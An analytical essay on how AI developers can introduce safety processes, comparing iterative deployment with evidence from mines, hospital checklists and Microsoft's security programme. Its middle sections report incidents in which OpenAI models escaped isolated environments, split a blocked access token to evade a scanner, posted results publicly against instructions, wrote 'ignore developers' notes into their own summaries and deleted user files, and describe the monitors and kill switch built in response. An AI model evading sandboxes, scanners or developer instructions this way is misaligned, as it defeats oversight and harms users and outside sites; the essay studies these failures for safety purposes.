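Extending a successful trial has often been the hardest step. Mumford writes that few sociotechnical projects had any long-term success. Trist describes an American mine where a trial went well until workers outside it came to resent the privileges of those inside, which split the union. At a textile company in India, group working spread through the weaving sheds, but the less automated sheds slowly returned to their old ways of working after training lapsed and new managers arrived who did not know the history of the change. An AI developer replaces managers and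 reorganises teams far more often than a mine does, so it should choose the second team before the first trial ends, give the first team no special rewards, and train every new manager in safety review.

### When there is no time for a trial

One objection is that "change everything together" is useless advice to a developer with a dangerous model and a release date next week. Coiera, who is sympathetic to the approach, raises a similar problem in *Putting the technical back into socio-technical systems research*. He argues that socio-technical research has been good at explaining why computer systems fail but must also help people design better ones.

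The best reply is that an organisation can change tools and working relations together on a small scale. In an afternoon, a developer can name one person who may stop the release, give her the test results it already has, and rehearse the decision once with the executive who would hear it. The tool and the rule are crude and the training is minimal, but they fit together. This would probably do more good than spending a week perfecting the test report when nobody has the authority to act on it.

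Leveson's preference for removing hazards also helps decide what to change first. A developer can immediately make changes that work without anyone's judgement or courage, such as using software to block the release of untested versions or keeping a model off the network when it doesn't need access. When a control depends on someone noticing a problem and speaking up, that person needs the authority and training to do so from the start.

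The view is much less helpful when choosing between two urgent processes, or when even a small trial could do serious harm. The evidence from the mines also doesn't show how much a developer loses by changing one part now and the others six months later. Researchers would need to compare teams that changed one thing with teams that changed several, as some have done in surgery.

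## The case for adding safeguards as experience shows the need

A small trial teaches a developer things that nobody could have told it beforehand, and some people would develop all of a company's safety processes through such trials. In OpenAI's version, iterative deployment, the company releases systems in steps and uses what it learns from each one to improve the safeguards before the next. In the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) credited this practice with improving its procedures as well as its technology.

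### What OpenAI expects to learn from use

OpenAI's reasoning depends on how it expects AI to develop. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025), the company explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, to arrive in a single jump. A developer that expects a jump can only practise for it, by treating today's weaker systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, the current system is the best guide to the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

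The best example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few staff were using an unreleased model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. It did things that the company's tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on an internal messaging channel, but the task instructions said to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its isolated environment and then submitted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the environment blocked them. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so it split the token in two and rejoined the pieces when the program ran.

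OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then gave staff limited access again, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

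### Why not build everything in advance

The split token shows how hard it is to write rules for dangers nobody has seen. Many controls for AI assistants checked one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable by itself. A committee writing detailed monitoring rules in 2023 would probably have required that kind of check. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its first policy, so it left the upper levels mostly blank.

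Rules that staff find pointless may also teach them to ignore rules in general. Suppose the invented developer had started its monitoring a year before its models could do anything dangerous. An engineer who answered ten alerts a week would have read about 500 false ones by the time a real one arrived. OpenAI has two practices that seem meant to avoid this. It treats revision as part of its Preparedness Framework, so that the document doesn't stay fixed as methods go out of date, and it has kept adjusting its new monitor to interrupt people less often. The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on managers' and engineers' accounts of their own experience. It would be stronger if someone had compared how carefully teams with few rules and teams with many follow the important ones.

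Heavy review also takes time and computing power from research. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that stronger security for its research environments had caused "great cost and delays", and in November it acknowledged that its newer requirements slow down releases. A developer that had adopted such measures in 2023, when most models could only produce text, would have gained little safety. But the measures were so disruptive at OpenAI partly because it added them late. After the attack on Hugging Face, engineers had to examine each halted research job to decide whether it could safely resume, and weeks later many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Adding some of the safeguards earlier might have reduced the cost and delays.

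The effect on recruitment is even less certain. Researchers who dislike delay can move to a faster rival, as Arnold feared, but OpenAI has also lost people, including Robinson and Leike, who thought it was moving too fast.

### Thresholds

Safety frameworks set capability thresholds, and stricter safeguards apply only once a model reaches one. This makes adding safeguards when they are needed a written rule. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies typically test for these capabilities during training, before release and afterwards. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical.

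A threshold is a compromise between planning and waiting. The developer decides what would count as evidence of danger early, before anyone has a launch to protect, but adds the safeguard only when that evidence appears. The evidence is supposed to come from a test, so the developer does not have to wait for an accident.

Waiting for a test to show that safeguards are needed works only if the test gives a clear answer in time, which Anthropic's biology tests did not. When OpenAI faced a similar problem with Astra in August 2026, it applied stricter controls, saying it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. That is a sensible way to handle an ambiguous test, though it again imposes the burden of safeguards before the need is clear.

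A company can also set the threshold in the wrong place. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The models involved were therefore below the level at which the framework required safeguards throughout development.

### Brundage and roon

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, helped to spread the term "iterative deployment". In October 2026, after Robinson criticised the practice in his resignation essay, Brundage wrote that he regretted spreading the term. He thought the idea might briefly have made sense at the time of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but no longer did, now that people had linked many deaths to AI and the industry was heading towards risks of extinction. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" told him not to regret it. Roon called iterative deployment "a massive success" and said that if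 AI had now become too dangerous to scale much further, people would know this thanks to iterative deployment. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange in thezvi.

Brundage then said that a developer should obviously learn from experience what it cannot learn in any other way. He objected to releasing systems with flaws that the company already knows about, which speeds up shipping without speeding up learning. He added that people mean very different things by the term. He had no regrets if it meant getting some real-world experience instead of holding models back for ever, but he said he should have foreseen that it would end up "giving license to sloppiness".

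The long-running model mostly passes Brundage's test. OpenAI's staff did not know that it would spend an hour looking for a way out, and they found out by using it under supervision. GPT-5.6 Sol, which deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, may fail the test. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. A general warning does not prove that the company knew of this particular fault. But if it did, it learned little from users' data losses that it could not have learned by testing the model on dummy files.

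Developers often know about a gap in their safeguards without knowing whether a model would exploit it. For example, a developer's monitor might be unable to read commands sent through one particular tool. Running the model anyway could show whether it misuses that tool, but the developer could learn this more safely by fixing the monitor first and then watching. Before each release or training run, a manager could ask what the company expects to learn and whether it could learn the same thing from a safer experiment.

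One weakness of Roon's defence is that it counts bad results in favour of iterative deployment. If releases go well, the practice works, and if they go badly, it has revealed the danger. Hardly any outcome could count against it, except one so bad that nobody could use the lesson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, worries about that outcome. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid it, rather than work things out along the way.

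OpenAI would reply that small steps make such a surprise unlikely. Its own example somewhat weakens that reply, because a model that was only more persistent than its predecessors behaved in ways the old tests did not cover. The company also concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive.

In March 2025 Brundage argued that OpenAI's account of its approach favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI now presents its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as the excessive caution of people who expected a sudden jump. According to The Decoder, Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 gradually, which was already iterative deployment. In his version of iterative deployment, the developer looks for evidence of safety before each step rather than continuing until someone proves that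 there is danger.

### When failure is safe to learn from

Engineers who run ordinary software routinely learn from failures. Slack, the workplace messaging company, wanted to catch faulty updates earlier, limit how much of the service a single fault could affect, and recover faster. Its engineers spent about three months building automatic monitoring and another three on alerts and a way to reverse an update by hand. They then automated the reversal, which kept the effect on customers below ten minutes. Slack could add these safeguards gradually because a bad update usually caused only a short interruption.

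Learning from failure is therefore fairly safe when failures are small, visible, reversible and reported to people who can act on them. Tests inside an AI developer might seem to meet these conditions, since few people use the model and the company owns the computers. OpenAI's record in 2026 shows how far they do.

Limiting the number of users does not keep a failure small if the model can reach the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents in which agents under test acted online without permission, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI has since concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. That would make most failures smaller, as long as the isolation holds. The isolation failed on 20 September,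 when a model found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses.

This escape was at least visible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI also tested its newer monitoring on a simulation of the July incident, and got a warning more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the original incident. The simulation is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had expanded the system after studying that incident. A model can also obscure its own failures, unlike a faulty update. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that wrote instructions to ignore its developers' messages into the summaries it kept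 of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.

The hardest part is making failures reversible. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that an OpenAI run in September should have stopped automatically but didn't, that staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then built Control Room, a central system that can cut off any research job within 35 seconds. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the company kept this system separate from the researchers' own code because that code changes too often to hold a critical safeguard.

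However, stopping a model does not undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's unauthorised submission to GitHub, but other people had seen it, and six later record-breaking entries built on it. That leak did no harm, but in other incidents agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images, which nobody can take back.

The company has been slowest to report its failures, which other developers could not learn from before hearing about them. The six incidents it disclosed on 16 September dated as far back as the previous October. Earlier in September, outside researchers had described about 17,000 posts OpenAI's agents had left on a little-used German wiki, and the company admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

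OpenAI now lets any employee flag a case. It promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations can take longer. The company sets these deadlines itself because the industry has no common standard. It has also agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its models, code and monitoring records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links this agreement to political pressure and notes that California's lawsuit cites 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control.

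OpenAI did learn something between July and September. The second escape it reported did much less damage than the first, and staff knew about it within minutes. But the safeguards it had added in August did not prevent the second escape, and most of the improvements that made it safer to learn from failures came after outsiders had been harmed.

A developer that wants to learn from experience should therefore have isolation, a monitor, a reliable way to stop a run, and a way to report bad news before it starts a risky run, even if all four are simple. It can learn the rest from experience, including which behaviours to test for and how many false alarms people will tolerate. OpenAI has moved in this direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which proposes that developers should have to document their safety evidence before they continue any advanced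 reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power.

### Where the four views disagree

The four views about what to change first differ on questions of fact, so evidence can help to choose between them. People who start with tools and formal structure expect a procedure to work before the culture has changed, whereas those who start with culture expect staff to treat the procedure as paperwork. They also disagree about who has to start the change, since a board can order an audit but cannot order researchers to speak up. They disagree about whether lessons from hospitals, airlines and coal mines apply to work that changes every few months, or whether AI developers have to learn mostly from their own mistakes. Finally, they disagree about whether the failure in real incidents lies in the detector, the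 rule about who may act, people's willingness to act, or the way these fit together.

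## Does a procedure work before the culture has changed? Evidence from hospitals

Surgeons and intensive care doctors, like AI researchers, were used to working fast and relying on their own judgement when hospitals introduced formal safety procedures. Since the early 2000s, many hospitals have counted how many patients died or fell ill before and after introducing such a procedure. Some saw large improvements within months, while others using the same procedure saw almost none. Researchers have also compared hospitals that had adopted a procedure with those that had not, or compared different kinds of change. AI developers have not run comparisons like these.

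### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items are physical tasks, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the operation. Others require people to talk. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what worries them about the case.

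Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tried the checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They recorded several hundred operations at each hospital, introduced the checklist over a week to a month, and then recorded several hundred more. Their results made the checklist famous, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

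In July 2010, Ontario's health ministry began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with one starting three months after.

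| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients who died | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% (not a significant change) |
| Patients with complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% (not a significant change) |
| How the checklist arrived | A local leader, managers' support, training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting of use; no standard training |
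| Source of the results | Data collectors whom the researchers had trained | Administrative health records |

The Ontario study was large enough to detect an effect as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found. Its results are consistent with anything from a drop of about a fifth in the odds of death to a very slight rise, but not with deaths falling by nearly half. People have explained the difference in three ways.

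#### Perhaps Ontario's teams used the checklist badly

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92 per cent of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98 per cent from then on. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted such figures in an editorial published with the study, and The Hospitalist summarised his view in the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Usually a coordinator at the hospital noted whether the team had completed the list, so a team could be recorded as compliant even if it mumbled through the list while the surgeon scrubbed.

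Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. Patients whose teams completed it had much lower odds of dying than patients treated before the checklist was introduced, while those whose teams completed only part of it did no better than the earlier patients. But teams are also more likely to skip items when a patient is already in serious trouble, so this doesn't prove that completing the checklist saves lives. Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients probably explain much of the poor result for incomplete checklists.

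Nobody observed operations in Ontario for the study, so the evidence that the checklist was used badly there is indirect. Nearly all the hospitals had also run a special or educational programme when they introduced it, and early adopters, who were presumably keener, did no better than hospitals that waited. Even so, the reporting rule gave every hospital a reason to report high compliance but no particular reason to make sure that staff talked through the checklist properly. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this to lead to decoupling, where the formal procedure is separated from what staff actually do.

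#### Perhaps the first study was wrong

Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals. They decided against randomly assigning the checklist to some operating theatres because staff in the others would have picked it up. Staff also knew they were part of a study, which often makes people work more carefully (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement was just as clear after the researchers adjusted for whether an observer was in the room, but this doesn't rule out the effect, since staff knew about the study either way.

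The researchers tracked six of the safety steps, but better performance of those steps can't explain why complications fell at two of the hospitals. At one, in a rich country, teams had already carried out all six in 94 per cent of operations. That rate didn't change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At the other, complications fell even though teams carried out all six slightly less often than before. The new conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure how often these took place. Extra attention or luck could also explain the improvement.

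The likely cause is much easier to see at one of the poorer hospitals, where the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Three of the eight hospitals changed where staff gave the antibiotics, because patients who received them on the ward often then waited too long for surgery. Staff didn't need to think differently about safety to make this change.

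Both studies could be roughly right, because a checklist may help a lot where teams often miss a basic step and little where they rarely do. In the first study's richer hospitals, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

#### Perhaps Ontario needed more time

Urbach and colleagues studied the fourth to sixth months after each hospital started using the checklist. That may have been too early to see an effect if the checklist works by gradually making nurses more willing to speak up.

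But Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week of use and found a large improvement within months, so anyone who thinks Ontario needed years has to explain why those eight hospitals didn't. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results for Ontario over longer and shorter periods.

In a reply published by Longwoods, Canadian doctors who had helped to introduce the checklist objected to the Ontario study's method and conclusions, and feared that its publication would do patients a disservice. Urbach and colleagues had already answered the general point, noting that by 2014 no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked, although they thought researchers could run one by assigning whole groups at random.

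The Ontario study better shows what happens when an authority orders a procedure everywhere and relies on self-reported compliance. The eight-hospital study is closer to what willing hospitals achieve with a local leader and outside help, though it probably overstates the benefit. An AI developer that announces a release review to all its teams and tracks the completion rate on a dashboard is doing much the same as Ontario did.

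### Michigan's intensive care units

A central line is a thin tube that doctors put into a large vein, with its tip near the heart, to give drugs and fluids. Bacteria can travel along it into the blood. Estimates in 2006 were that up to 28,000 patients a year died after such infections in American intensive care units.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a project in 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. The researchers asked doctors to follow five practices already known to reduce these infections: wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient properly, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin, and remove catheters that are no longer needed.

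This programme is about the closest that hospitals have come to trying culture first on a large scale. Each unit began with a scheme to improve its safety culture and a daily sheet of goals for each patient, then started work on the infections and a separate pneumonia project. To prevent the infections, units used a checklist and a trolley stocked with everything a doctor needed. Except in an emergency, staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step. Teams got a monthly count of their infections. The researchers also wrote to the hospitals' chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 84 per cent of the hospitals stocked it.

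Before the work on infections, the typical unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 days that patients spent with a line. Within three months, at least half the units were reporting none. The average, which a few units with high rates had pushed up, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 18 months and was still falling late in the study.

This study also had no comparison group. Every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date, so the researchers could not randomise them. Almost half the units supplied no figures from before they started, though results were similar among those with complete records. Nobody checked how well staff followed the five practices. Pronovost and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how much the culture programme had contributed.

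Later studies make it more likely that the effect was real. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites two. One compared the Michigan group with 364 hospitals in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell in the Michigan group, but there was no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. The other was a randomised trial in other hospitals, where infections fell faster with the programme than under the general trend. These studies are good evidence for the whole package, but they don't show that the culture work had to come first, or that the units needed it at all.

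In *Explaining Michigan*, Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues (2011) criticised popular accounts for crediting a "simple checklist" with the programme's results. They warned that copying only the checklist would be like building imitation runways and waiting for wartime cargo planes to return, as islanders did in a story told by the physicist Richard Feynman. They thought several social pressures had mattered. Units joined partly because others were joining. They met regularly, saw infection figures, and came to regard infections as preventable. The organisers mostly persuaded people, but occasionally threatened those who fell behind.

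Meyer and Rowan argued that the wish to look like everyone else can lead organisations to adopt empty rules. In Michigan the same wish seems to have helped, perhaps because the units were comparing infections as well as paperwork. This explanation is only a theory that the researchers developed afterwards, without having observed the units, and two of them had led the programme.

### England repeats the programme

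Between 2009 and 2011, England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 intensive care units, which joined in four successive groups. Adult units in the first group began with 3.7 infections per 1,000 days. By the end, the rate for all adult units was 1.48, a fall of 60 per cent and a success by the standards of the original study.

Groups of units joined the programme at different times, and each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached after joining. The units still waiting had therefore been improving just as fast. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme didn't address, were also falling at the same pace. In a simple before-and-after study, all of this improvement would have looked like an effect of the programme.

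The waiting units were an imperfect comparison, because they had heard about the programme and some may have started early. The five practices also weren't new to them. They had been government policy since 2007, and several other campaigns had promoted them. *Explaining Matching Michigan* suggests that years of pressure from many sources had gradually changed how people worked.

#### What the observers saw

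For that study, Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. The programme had transformed the work in one of the 17 programme units, strengthened existing efforts in five, and changed little in 11.

Most of the units were already doing the technical part well, including the two outside the programme. Staff nearly always washed their hands and used chlorhexidine, and most units had a trolley or pack ready. Few had done much of the culture work. Only three of the 17 handed out the safety survey, and 11 struggled to involve an executive. Units could still follow the good practices and have low infection rates with only part of this work or none of it. This is the strongest hospital evidence against the view that culture must come first.

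Someone who thinks culture must change first could reply that it already had, by another route, since many staff now believed infections were preventable. That may be true, but then the change came partly from years of rules, targets and official guidance, as supporters of formal structure would predict.

The checklist itself contributed little. Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff were meant to use it while putting in the line, and only two always used it that way. The others had mostly learned the practices without it.

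In some units, staff still followed senior doctors rather than the rule. A junior doctor said he had put in lines wearing only gloves, because a certain consultant did it that way and would make the day miserable for anyone who didn't. By then the hospital had the policy, the evidence and probably the equipment, but nobody present was willing to tell the consultant to put on a gown.

Staff in the transformed unit had thought their infection rate was fine until they measured it and found it was high. A young consultant then had a senior nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if anything was wrong. He and the other consultants let nurses watch them as well, so junior doctors could see that the rule applied to everybody. It is hard to say whether this was a procedure or a change of culture, because the procedure itself involved nurses correcting consultants.

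Measurement didn't always have that effect. Some units with high rates blamed the data, while some with low rates concluded that they had nothing to learn. In one of these low-rate units, somebody crossed out "Matching" on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding".

### Training, redesign, or both

The most direct test of changing several things together comes from surgery. In *Combining Systems and Teamwork Approaches to Enhance the Effectiveness of Safety Improvement*, McCulloch, Morgan and colleagues report five studies of the same design in five British hospitals, each comparing teams that received a programme with teams that did not. One study tested teamwork training. Two tested ways of redesigning the work, one by writing standard procedures and the other by using "lean" methods, which come from Toyota's factories. The last two each combined training with one of these redesigns. Each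 programme lasted four months and involved everyone in the operating theatre, according to the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2017).

PeriopLeader (2016) summarises the results:

| | Communication and other teamwork skills | Technical performance | Use of the surgical checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | Better | No better | Better |
| Redesign alone | Better | Better | Better, but by less |
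| Both together | Better | Better | Better, except in how often teams attempted the pause before the first cut |

Technical performance did not improve when the researchers pooled all three single approaches, so the good result for redesign alone needs some caution. Redesign did improve teamwork, which fits with Hopkins, who would expect people to work together differently once the work itself changed. Training was better than redesign at getting people to use the checklist.

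The combined programmes did best, as the sociotechnical view predicts. But the researchers tested each approach in a separate study, so some of the difference may come from the hospitals rather than the programmes. They also measured how well teams worked rather than how many patients came to harm. According to ECRI (2016), later interviews with 23 hospital staff and 11 programme staff showed that the combined projects made staff more aware of problems and more able to act on them, but also tended to be more ambitious and sophisticated. More ambitious projects might have done better even without combining the approaches.

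The University of Oxford, where several of the researchers worked, concluded that hospitals often expect clinical staff to improve safety on top of their ordinary work, and that this won't achieve much unless experts help them. A developer that asks its researchers to design a release review between experiments probably won't achieve much without expert help either.

In 2010 Neily and colleagues reported on the link between a training programme for surgical teams and deaths after surgery at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Urbach and colleagues include this study among those that found a substantial effect, and point out that most of these combined a checklist with extensive team training. That pattern fits Ontario's disappointing result. But because the training and the checklist were introduced together, we can't tell from this result what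 either would have done alone.

### What follows about order

A procedure can work before anyone has spent years changing the culture. Infections in Michigan fell within months, and English units prevented them without doing most of the work on culture. Whether a procedure works this early seems to depend on what people have to do. A nurse can give an antibiotic on time whether or not she trusts the surgeon, but she needs much more confidence to tell him to stop.

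Attaching a monitor to a training run at an AI developer is like moving the antibiotics. Pausing a colleague's run at 2 a.m. is more like stopping the consultant, and it requires someone senior whose own runs other people can stop, just as the consultants in the transformed unit let others stop their insertions.

Ontario's experience suggests, but doesn't prove, that a mandate with self-reported compliance is a poor way to get the second kind of step done, because nobody knows how well the teams used the checklist.

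None of these studies compared one order with another. In Michigan every unit began with culture, and in England the units began by collecting data and then did the rest in any order. McCulloch and colleagues compared single changes with combined ones. Nobody has randomly assigned similar hospitals to start with either the checklist or the culture, or tested the stage model for hospitals that way. So the evidence supports combining the two more than putting either first.

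There is also less reason to hope that one good procedure will lead to general safety. Sutcliffe, Paine and Pronovost wrote in *Re-examining high reliability* that after 15 years of serious effort, American health care had not broadly reduced most kinds of harm to patients. They suspected that hospitals had mostly adopted separate fixes for separate problems. Pronovost had led the Michigan study, so he was not inclined to dismiss such fixes.

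### Why the results may not carry over to AI

Hospitals harm patients often enough that researchers can measure whether a new procedure reduces the harm. Haynes and colleagues recorded roughly 410 patients with complications before the checklist and 280 after it, in groups of similar size. Suppose an AI developer has four serious incidents in the year before a new review and two in the year after. This drop could easily happen by chance, and the developer would need many years to find out whether the review had helped, during which it would replace its models several times.

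Doctors also largely agree about what counts as harm, such as a bloodstream infection. But microbiologists at the English training days argued about how to define one, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that units varied substantially in how they detected and reported infections. A unit that takes fewer blood samples will find fewer infections. AI staff disagree about much more than definitions. When a model gets round a restriction to finish a task, one researcher may see a warning of disaster while another sees a bug in the restriction.

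The most important difference may be that the hospitals were introducing practices already known to work. Researchers had good evidence that chlorhexidine and timely antibiotics prevent infections, so the open question was whether staff would use them. An AI developer often doesn't know whether its test detects the danger, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. Staff could run such a test exactly as instructed and still miss the danger. If an incident followed, the developer might blame the culture when the fault was in the test.

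Surgeons can also learn by counting complications, because one patient's complication doesn't usually endanger the next patient. The harm from a catastrophe caused by a model wouldn't be limited in this way.

### A comparison an AI developer could run

Because incidents are scarce, a developer could plant faults, such as a false alert at night or a test report with a missing result, and count how many its teams catch. It could then copy the English design but assign the starting dates at random.

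Suppose it has twelve research teams and a new process for monitoring and stopping training runs. The process has two parts. One consists of the monitor, the alerts and written authority to pause a run. The other is work on culture, in which the team discusses past incidents and its managers practise hearing that a run has to stop. The trial could go like this:

1. For two months, nothing changes, and the developer measures how all twelve teams respond to planted faults.
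2. Four teams, chosen by lot, start in month three, four more in month four and the last four in month five.
3. Within each group of four, another draw decides which two teams get the tools and authority first and which two begin with the culture work.
4. Two months after starting, each team gets the part it lacks.
5. The developer measures every team for two more months, which brings the trial to the end of month eight.

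The waiting teams would show whether everyone was improving anyway. The second draw would test whether it matters if tools or culture work comes first, which the hospital studies never tested. If each team faced ten planted faults during its two months with only tools or only culture work, each half of the company would face 60. Suppose the teams with tools catch 45 and the teams with culture work catch 30. A gap that large would be hard to put down to luck, but the evidence would be weaker than it looks because one very good or very bad team can move the total a lot. If the two halves did equally well in the last two months, the order would seem to make little lasting difference.

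The developer would have to keep its existing safeguards throughout. Its most dangerous runs should get the monitor immediately and stay out of the trial. Someone outside the research teams should plant the faults and count the results, much as the Michigan organisers asked for infection figures from staff outside the units. That person should also count unnecessary pauses, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by pausing every run.

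Ideas would spread from the first teams to the others, probably faster than between English hospitals, because researchers in one company share code and message channels. This would make the process look less effective than it was. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals and choosing teams that seldom work together would limit this. The developer should also interview people in every team, because a trial can show that a process failed but not why. *How to study improvement interventions* recommends combining the two for this reason.

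The trial would provide little evidence about rare decisions, such as whether to cancel a release, because no team would make enough of them in eight months. Staff might also become unusually alert once they knew that someone was planting faults. The developer could check for this by comparing how quickly staff answered planted and real alerts, provided they couldn't tell the two apart when the phone rang.

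## Leaders or staff: who has to start the change?

In the English intensive care units, much depended on whether the consultants would accept correction, which suggests that leaders have to start any change that limits what powerful people may do. But leaders often don't know which change to make, and the staff who do know usually can't order it. At software companies, both leaders and staff have started changes involving thousands of engineers. Microsoft's leaders ordered a security drive in 2002, and volunteers at Google spent about five years persuading colleagues to test their code.

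### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001, two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through computers running Microsoft software, and a major flaw in Windows XP came to light within months of its release. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, sent a memo on what he called trustworthy computing. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) attributes the memo to growing dissatisfaction with Microsoft's security failures.

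The Windows division stopped its normal work for February and March. Steve Lipner, who ran Microsoft's response to security flaws, describes those months in Infosecurity Magazine's interview *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. His *Practical Assurance* reports that more than 8,000 developers, program managers and testers took part. Whole teams, including documentation writers, trained together and then reviewed the design and code of Windows for weaknesses.

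The order came well before the tools were ready, and Lipner remembers the effort as chaotic. His group was barely ahead of the developers it was teaching, and its method for working out how an attacker might get in was "pretty awful". It also tried to turn ordinary developers into penetration testers, who attack a system to find its faults. He now counts this among the biggest mistakes, because most people will never be good at it.

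The idea of pausing Windows development for security work came from below senior management. Microsoft already had a small team, the Secure Windows Initiative, which was supposed to read all the code in Windows and report the security bugs. Lipner calls that plan "completely naive", and the team had moved on to training other groups. Then the group that made .NET, a set of programming tools, decided to do only security work until its product looked fit to ship. Lipner's team proposed the same for Windows. He took the idea to his director and was soon pitching it to a vice-president. He recalls that they found themselves stopping other work on Windows before anyone had said yes or no.

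Gates had also been learning from staff. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the security engineer Michael Howard recalls a two-hour meeting in December 2001 where he explained security flaws to Gates and gave him a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Gates had read by the following Monday. A few days later another executive, Craig Mundie, shared the ideas that became the four pillars of the memo. So engineers supplied much of the content, but only the leaders could commit two months of everyone's time.

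#### What became compulsory

A company can't shut down its main product before every release. Matt Thomlinson, an engineer who had been building security controls for Windows, worried that Microsoft's security process wasn't consistent or repeatable. He proposed a permanent team to fix that, according to TechSpective's *The business world owes a lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014). In 2004 the security staff asked senior leaders to make the process compulsory for nearly everything the company made. Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, said they would do it without further discussion, and the meeting ended early.

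The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) took effect on 1 July 2004. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain what it required of any product that handled personal data, connected to a network or went to organisations:

- At the planning stage, the team gets a security adviser from a central group, who stays with it until release.
- During design, it draws up a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want, how they could reach it and what will stop them. Features that few customers need stay off by default.
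- While writing the code, engineers scan it automatically for known kinds of fault, feed it malformed input to see whether it breaks, and review one another's work.
- Before release, the team holds a concentrated round of security work. The central group then carries out a Final Security Review.
- After release, staff investigate each reported flaw and change whatever let it through.

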